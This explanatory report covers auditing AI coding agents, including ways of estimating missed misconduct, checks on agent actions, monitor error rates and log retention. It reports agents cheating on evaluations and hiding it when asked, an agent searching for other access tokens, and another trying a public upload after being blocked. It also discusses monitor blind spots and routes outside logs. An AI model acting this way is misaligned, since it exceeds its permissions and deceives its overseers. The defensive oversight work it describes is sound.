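In a larger project, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They used Docent to inspect 2,184 of the transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent came across the answers to its test online, though it didn't always use them. In simulated airline bookings, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, and another refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100.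 They also found that one agent's worked examples included questions from the test. By then they had spent $1,000 on runs they had to discard.

This search used six categories that the team had chosen beforehand, including broken instructions and shortcuts, so it was not fully open-ended. But the categories were broad, and one such as "broken instructions" can catch a specific mistake that nobody had predicted. The team also refined the questions as it went.

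AISI's July 2026 study defined cheating even more broadly, as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that gave the agent a shortcut to its goal. Every model tested attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest of the five rates reported, at 7.8%. The definition covers tricks that nobody has listed, but it leaves out extra activity that doesn't serve the goal, such as the cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba.

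*Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Reviewers therefore have to read the tool calls rather than rely on the agent's own account.

These finds show that open-ended review works, but not how much it misses. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They didn't measure misses, because confirming a flag in a long transcript is much easier than confirming that nothing is there. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly used human review to confirm the cheating that its search had found in old evaluation logs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and it has stated that, to the best of its knowledge, those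 results contain no undetected cheating. To support a stronger claim, it would need to estimate how many cases its reviewers miss.

### Planting known cases

A team can estimate how many cases a search misses by inserting transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many the search finds. If the team inserts 50 and the search finds 40, its recall (the share of all cases that it finds) is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. If the same search finds 24 real cases, the estimated total is 24 / 0.8 = 30, so about six remain unseen.

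This estimate assumes that real cases are as easy to find as planted ones. If the search catches 80% of the planted cases but only 20% of the real ones, the 24 real cases it found are part of a total of about 120, and 96 remain unseen. The search would still have found 40 of the 50 planted cases, so that result can't show whether real cases are harder to find. GovAI's advice to make synthetic attacks realistic addresses this, but somebody still has to imagine each attack. Planted cases therefore measure how well the search finds behaviour that people have thought of, and provide little evidence about how well it finds other behaviour.

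Teams can make the test more informative by having people who haven't seen the search's instructions write the cases, or by using real incidents discovered in some other way. In a small test of this second kind, Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents that the company already knew about. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the result doesn't rule out recall that low.

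### Reading a random sample of what the search passed over

Dubois and colleagues recommend that teams also review some of the transcripts that a search did not flag. If the sample is random, the reviewers don't have to guess what the missed cases look like. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contains a case, the probability that *n* random ones contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of

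*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random from 10 million unflagged ones and find no cases. The bound is then 0.1%, so up to 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts could contain a case. If the reviewers found one case, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, or 16,000 transcripts.

Random sampling works well for ruling out widespread misconduct but very poorly for ruling out a few serious incidents. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 10 million transcripts contain misconduct, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million of them and find no cases. Anthropic found four serious incidents in a collection 48 times as large, so the cases that matter most may be far too rare for random sampling to detect.

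The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. A team can test this by mixing known cases into the sample. If reviewers recognise 30 out of 40 known cases, the bound should rise from 0.1% to about 0.13%, or 13,000 transcripts. Reviewers should also know what the task was in each transcript, because sending a file to an outside address could be either misconduct or part of the assignment.

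Sampling where cases are more likely gives a tighter bound. Suppose only 200,000 of the 10 million transcripts come from agents that had internet access. If reviewers find nothing in 3,000 of those, at most about 200 of the 200,000 contain a case. But this bound doesn't cover the other 9.8 million transcripts, and reviewers could be wrong that those agents were offline. Anthropic made that kind of mistake in its first review of old transcripts.

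### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects their inspections have missed.

Suppose search A finds 20 cases of misconduct in a set of transcripts, search B finds 15, and six cases are on both lists. B found six of A's 20 cases, or 30%. If B also finds 30% of all the cases, then its 15 cases are 30% of the total, which must be 50:

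total ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together, the searches have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different cases, so about 21 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a common correction for small numbers, Chapman's formula, which yields (21 × 16) / 7 − 1 = 47. The usual 95% interval runs from 27 to 67, but a total below 29 is impossible because the searches have already found 29.

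False alarms also distort the estimate. If three of B's 15 finds are mistakes, the right calculation is 20 × 12 / 6 = 40, so counting them adds ten nonexistent cases to the estimate. People should therefore confirm each find before comparing the lists.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes that the two searches miss cases independently. In practice some cases are obvious, and both searches find those. Suppose there are really 100 cases, of which 20 are easy to spot and 80 are hard:

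| | Real cases | Search A finds | Search B finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Hard | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The totals are again 20, 15 and 6, so the formula still gives 50, half the true number. B found 30% of A's cases but only 15% of all 100, because A's cases were mostly easy.

More generally, let *a* and *b* be the chances that A and B find a particular case. The estimate comes out at roughly

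true total × (average of *a* × average of *b*) / (average of *a* × *b*).

In the table, the averages are 0.20 and 0.15. Their product is 0.03, but the average of *a* × *b* is 0.06, so the estimate is half the true total. Whenever the searches tend to find the same cases, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. Another 1,000 cases that neither search can recognise would not change the three totals.

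If a company runs the same AI reviewer twice with different instructions, both runs will probably miss the same kinds of activity, and a large overlap in what they find will look like evidence that little remains unseen. Two searches that work differently are better, for example one that reads tool calls and one that starts from network records. But if each specialises in a different kind of misconduct, they will seldom find the same cases, and the estimate of unseen activity will be too high.

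One remedy is to use a random sample as one of the searches. Every case then has the same chance of being in the sample, so the result isn't biased even if the other search finds mostly easy cases, as long as the reviewers recognise every case in the sample. But if there are only 50 cases in 10 million transcripts, a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the formula only works if both searches find at least one of the same cases.

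Capture-recapture is still worth doing when a company already runs several monitors, because counting the cases that more than one monitor caught takes very little work. When the monitors probably share blind spots, it is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum.

### Activity that no record contains

These methods estimate only what a search missed in the records it examined. Planted cases test whether the search finds activity that was recorded, a random sample can include only transcripts that exist, and two searches of the same transcripts both miss whatever the transcripts omit. Even 3,000 clean transcripts are no evidence against an upload that the harness didn't log. Finding that upload requires a channel independent of the harness.

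As a partial exception, capture-recapture can estimate how many actions all the logs lost if it compares two or more separate logs instead of two searches of one log. Theodoro (2026) tested this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* by replaying recorded agent sessions and keeping three records: the agent software's own log, the receiving server's access log, and the final state of the data, including outgoing messages. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the programs that forwarded the two logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions were then missing from all three records.

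The estimate treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other. In 269 of 277 usable runs, its 95% interval contained the true number of actions. The typical error was about four actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. This is a good result, though Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly late calls. If those count as failures, the test doesn't establish the target success rate of 90%.

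The estimate needed the final state as well as the two logs. When Theodoro compared only the logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The logs had lost entries during the same outages, so their remaining entries overlapped far too much, as happens when two searches find the same easy cases.

Earlier experiments, which deleted entries from complete logs, show how the method fails:

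| What went wrong | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|
| The logs had no shared ID, so entries were matched by what the action did | 89% on office tasks, 40% on infrastructure tasks |
| The agent used a batch tool whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| The logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show | 19% |
| The logs lost entries in blocks of 12 | 56% |

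None of these failures was visible in the estimate. In the third row, the intervals were barely wider than when everything worked. Theodoro therefore sets out conditions that someone has to confirm from the system's design. Entries in different logs need exact matching IDs, at least two logs must list every action on every route, and one record must be of a different kind. That record must be as likely to show the actions that the logs lose together as it is to show other actions, and the interval has to allow for actions being lost in blocks. The method is meant for systems without a trusted counter that numbers every action, since a counter would make the estimate unnecessary.

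These conditions fit accidental losses much better than deliberate evasion. An agent trying to avoid the logs would look for a route that none of them covers, and the estimate can't include actions taken there. No agent in the main test was trying to hide anything. Even when the method works, it estimates only the number of missing actions, so a company that learns it is missing 20 still doesn't know whether they were calendar lookups or uploads.

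## How can a check in the other direction be added without too many false alarms?

To run a ceiling check on live work, a company needs a list of what its agents were supposed to do and a record, not written by the agents, of what they did. The main difficulty is that agents do many harmless things that aren't on the list, and somebody has to explain each one.

For example, a company might use agents to maintain its code. An agent receives a ticket describing a bug, edits its own copy of the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. The company's existing floor check confirms that the tests passed and the pull request exists. Ticket 4127 is about wrong dates on invoices. The agent fixes the dates but also uploads a bundle of debugging files to a public code-sharing site, and one of the files contains a database password. The floor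 check still passes because it covers only the tests and the pull request.

### A procedure for the coding agent

The company first decides which activity the new check covers, because "everything the agents do" is too vague to count. It lists the places where an agent's actions can have an effect: the service that hosts the shared code, the cloud account, the store of passwords and keys, and the network. It leaves out edits to the agent's own copy of the code because colleagues will see them in the pull request.

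Next, it collects a log from each of those places instead of relying on the agents' transcripts. Many teams would have to set up these logs from scratch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 53% restricted what their agents could access, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

The logs should cover all activity from the agents' machines, not just activity under the agents' own accounts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. If an agent finds and uses an engineer's token, the code host will record its actions under the engineer's name.

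The third step is to match the recorded actions against the expected set. The company gives each run a temporary credential tied to its ticket number, so every service logs the same identifier. For ticket 4127, the services recorded 46 actions, and 44 of them match the expected set: 31 package downloads from an approved server, nine uploads of code to the ticket's own branch (a separate line of changes), three comments on the ticket and one pull request. The other two are a visit to an unlisted documentation site and a 1.8-megabyte upload to the code-sharing site.

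A reviewer then explains or escalates each remaining item, using the ticket and the services' logs rather than the agent's own account. The documentation page covers the date library the agent was fixing, so the reviewer records that reason and closes the item. Nothing in the ticket explains the upload, so the reviewer escalates it.

The company also has to decide how much unexplained activity to tolerate. A single percentage works badly. In the run that leaked the password, two of the 46 items were unexplained, or about 4%, so a 5% tolerance would pass it. A separate tolerance for each type of action works better, such as allowing any number of visits to public documentation but no uploads to unlisted sites.

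Somebody must also have the authority to act. In this example, an on-call engineer has 15 minutes to look at an escalated item and can stop the run without asking the team that started it. OpenAI had no such rule in June, when it let a run continue after an alert. An upload can finish in seconds, before the engineer can stop it, so the company should block that type of action in advance.

Finally, the company tests the whole arrangement. Each week, a colleague who doesn't maintain the expected set plants a few extra actions with fake passwords, such as an upload, a change to another team's code, and a script that contacts an outside server during a permitted test run. The company records how many reach a person and how long that takes.

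Some planted cases should stay secret from the people who tune the monitor. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI classifier to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research wrote attacks against this classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using one set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Without the second set, Anthropic couldn't have known whether the classifier had improved in general or only against the attacks used to strengthen it.

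### Twenty thousand items a day

The run for ticket 4127 left only two items to explain. But suppose the company's agents make a million tool calls a day and 2% fall outside the expected set. Reviewers would then have 20,000 items to read each day. At three minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or a full day's work for 125 people. If ten of the items were harmful, or one in 2,000, each reviewer would come across one about every 12 or 13 working days.

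AI companies review far less than this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. They also calculate from OpenAI's figures that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs went to a person for review. If reviewers at the company in the example read 50 randomly chosen unexpected items a week, they would come across a harmful one about every 40 weeks.

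Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because people who approve harmless items all day stop looking closely. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each session included one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts.

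Still, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real projects. Across 11,429 reviews of code written by agents, 400 repeat reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience. Their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%, and neither trend was slowing. Approval rates rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, so better agents probably don't explain the rise.

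*ParallelPilot* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them. False alarms therefore waste reviewers' time and also make them more likely to miss a harmful item.

### Strict and lenient mocks

Software testers have argued about this trade-off since at least 2008. In a test, a mock stands in for a real service and records the calls the program makes to it. In Mockito, a testing tool for Java, one command verifies that an expected call happened (a floor check). Another, verifyNoMoreInteractions(), fails the test if the program made any call that the test hasn't verified (a ceiling check). Mockito runs the ceiling check only if the tester asks for it. A rival tool, EasyMock, requires the tester by default to declare every call in advance, according to guidance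 in Chromium's code repository.

Mockito's documentation advises against using `verifyNoMoreInteractions()`, its check for extra calls, in every test because this leads to "overspecified, less maintainable tests". On the project's mailing list, szczepiq (2008), in *verifyNoMoreInteractions() trap*, wrote that the check should be used only where relevant. According to the post, a method that always calls the same two services doesn't need it, but a method that chooses between calls depending on a condition does, because an extra call could show that the program took the wrong branch.

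Google Mock, a similar tool for C++, has three settings for calls that nobody declared. A "nice" mock ignores them, a "naggy" one prints a warning, and a "strict" one fails the test. According to a comment in DragonFly BSD's copy of the source code, naggy was the default, but the developers planned to switch to nice because nice mocks generally make tests easier to maintain.

In a Chromium developers' discussion, *Using NiceMock?* (2016), Adam Rice instead preferred strict mocks because they catch more bugs. Rice considered the default naggy mocks useless because an engineer who sees their warnings scroll past can't tell whether they matter. An agent monitor that logs unexpected actions without requiring anyone to explain them has the same problem. Rice also used to declare some calls with a minimum count of zero, so they were allowed but not required. A company can likewise divide an agent's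 actions into required, permitted and unexpected. Nobody would then have to review a permitted action, such as a visit to a documentation site.

Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter from Google's guidance on software engineering, describes a typical overly strict test. It is supposed to check that a greeting includes the user's name, but it also fails if somebody changes the wording or removes an icon. Some Google engineers jokingly call such tests "change-detector tests". The chapter recommends checking calls that change something, such as sending an email, and generally not checking calls that only return information. A testing book from Manning recommends using mocks only for services whose interactions are visible to outside applications.

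All of this is practical experience and opinion, with no measurements of how many bugs each approach misses. Strict checks would probably raise more false alarms for agents than it suggests, because an ordinary program's calls change only when somebody edits the code, while an agent can take a different route on every run. But the advice to ignore reads doesn't transfer well to agents. Those tests guard against programmers' mistakes, where an extra read seldom does any harm, whereas an agent that reads a password file may be about to use it.

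### Reducing the number of items

The company can start by writing the expected set as classes of action, such as "download any package from the approved server", rather than as exact commands. This could remove most of the 20,000 items, but the check will also ignore any harmful action that fits a class. Suppose the agent may install any package named in the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project needs. The agent could add a malicious package to the manifest and then install it. To catch this, the rule should cover only packages that were in the manifest before the run started.

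The company can also be strict about actions that are irreversible or reach outsiders, and more lenient about the rest. Auto mode does this in three tiers. It allows a fixed list of tools that can only read or search, and it allows edits inside the project because version control keeps a history of them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. For the coding agent, graded tolerances might look like this:

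| Action | Tolerance | What the rule could still excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's code and public web pages | Any number, with a random sample for review | A web request with a password hidden in the address |
| Editing its own copy of the code | Any number, since colleagues review the pull request | A deliberate flaw that colleagues overlook |
| Reading passwords and keys | Only those the ticket requires | Misuse of a password that the agent was allowed to read |
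| Changing shared code or running services | None without a person's approval | A harmful change that the person approves out of habit |
| Uploading to unlisted sites | None | An upload to a stranger's project on a listed site |

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor for coding agents that scores each action from 1 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. If an agent reads a password file unnecessarily and has done nothing suspicious before, the action scores 5. The default threshold for blocking is 6, so the monitor would normally allow the read and have to catch whatever the agent did with the password.

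Grouping helps when many items have the same explanation. Suppose 6,000 of the 20,000 items are transfers to or from one unlisted server. If they are all package downloads, a reviewer can close them together. But if one is an upload, a reviewer who reads five at random has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Grouping by direction and size as well as by server would separate the upload from the downloads.

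### How well automatic triage works

An AI model can also sort the items before people see them. Auto mode's classifier first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower review, with written reasoning, of whatever the filter flags. Watcher Live also passes suspicious actions from a cheap model to a more powerful one. The best public figures come from companies that sell such monitors.

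| Monitor | False alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls | 6.6% of 52 real cases |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% of the same calls | 17% of the same cases |
| Auto mode, both stages, planted data leaks | Not tested | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands from the August experiment | Not tested | 11% of 1,053 |
| Watcher Live, default version | None among planted actions scored 1 to 3 | 7.1% of planted actions scored 8 to 10 |
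| Watcher Live, cheaper version | Under 1% of planted actions scored 1 to 3 | 11.6% of planted actions scored 8 to 10 |

The second stage of auto mode cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21 but makes misses about 2.6 times as common. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because it comes from real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

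If auto mode's rates held for the 20,000 unexpected calls, it would raise about 80 false alarms and catch about eight of the ten harmful calls. A small team could handle that many alarms, and roughly one in 11 would be real. This is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, most of it routine. At that rate, the full million calls would produce 4,000 false alarms. If all of those were among the 20,000 unexpected calls, only about one alarm in 480 would be real.

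Apollo Research estimates that the default version of Watcher Live adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running an agent and 6% to 8% to the time it takes. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions on Apollo's own traffic, about 6% go to the more powerful model, and Watcher Live blocks fewer than one in 1,000. At that rate, the company in the example could still have up to 1,000 calls blocked a day. The published detection rates cover only the two ends of the severity scale, not actions scored 4 to 7, which are probably harder to judge.

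Automatic triage mainly clears actions that appear to have permission. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

Using all four methods together compounds the loss of harmful items as well as the reduction in harmless ones. If each method removed 80% of the harmless items it received and kept 85% of the harmful ones, reviewers would get about 32 harmless items and five harmful ones a day. They could manage that workload, but about half of the harmful actions would never reach them. The company therefore has to send its planted cases through the whole sequence, because testing each filter separately would make the total loss look too small.

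### Lists that absorb every exception

A list of expected actions can also get weaker over time. When a flagged action turns out to be harmless, the easiest way to prevent another alarm is to add the action to the list, and the new entry is usually broader than the case required.

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed language interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a Python script can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These were individuals avoiding interruptions, but a security team with 20,000 items to explain has a similar incentive to write broad rules.

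Suppose the team adds 30 exceptions a week, and one in 200 also covers something harmful. After a year, the list has 1,560 exceptions and about eight serious gaps. The check now raises fewer alarms, so the team may believe it has improved.

Reviewers can also be wrong to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the flaws stayed in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

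Each exception should name a specific action, an owner and an expiry date. The team should rerun old planted cases whenever the list of exceptions changes, and delete exceptions that nobody uses. According to the tutorial site Baeldung, Mockito similarly reports an error if a tester prepares a response for a call that never happens. Auto mode sets aside allow-rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

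### Blocking actions in advance

A company can instead block everything outside the expected set, an approach called default-deny. For the upload in ticket 4127, this is clearly better than detection because the password never leaves the company. False alarms also take much less work to handle. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. If the classifier wrongly blocked 4,000 of the million daily calls, the result would mostly be 4,000 retries instead of 4,000 reviews. Auto mode involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

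Default-deny also has drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because somebody has to configure every new capability. An agent that can't do something one way may also try a worse way. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The company should record such attempts.

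A safeguard can also be off without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content blocked nothing in conversations with outside contractors who rate its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged content. A later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

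With the logging off, an empty log could have meant that nobody had asked for anything dangerous or that the filter wasn't working. A floor check would have distinguished the two cases. Each day, a program could send a harmless test request that the filter must refuse, then confirm both the refusal and the log entry. The request has to take the same route as the real traffic, because a test on Anthropic's public service wouldn't have revealed a setting that affected only contractors.

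Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every cybersecurity evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. The model may find routes that the designers overlooked. But neither test can rule out other routes, so the company still needs to check an independent network log for traffic that got past the barrier.

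Detection can partly make up for barriers that fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three break-ins it reported in July, auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. Its newer real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic built them after the incidents. A company could reasonably block the few types of action it can't undo, and use detection for the rest and for when a block fails.

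### Privacy and the concentration of sensitive data

A complete record of a coding agent's activity is also attractive to thieves because it can contain the company's source code, passwords from command output, customers' details from bug reports and employees' messages. Each independent copy makes tampering easier to detect but gives thieves another place to steal the record from.

AI companies and their customers have already clashed over how long to keep such data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has generally required prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days since June 9, 2026, even for organisations whose data was not stored before. Its reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests.

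Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to connect signals from separate conversations, but without retaining customers' data. OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree that monitors need to link activity over time, but not on whether this requires keeping customers' data.

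By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations that an automated system has flagged, and a tamper-proof log records every time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the activity and send any warnings to the customer's staff. This avoids collecting many companies' secrets in one place and suits banks and law firms, where rules often restrict who may see the data. But it gives outsiders less assurance, because the company that runs the agents also holds the records and decides how to respond to the warnings.

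Deleting records early also limits later investigations. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, in evaluation transcripts that the 30-day rule doesn't cover. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, it could not have searched them.

For the coding agent, the company could delete the contents after 30 days but keep the identifiers, times, destinations and sizes for a year. Months later, an investigator could still find the 1.8-megabyte upload from ticket 4127 and trace it to the right run, but couldn't read the bundle to learn that it contained a password. If the company also kept a hash of the bundle, the investigator could check whether a copy found elsewhere was the same file.
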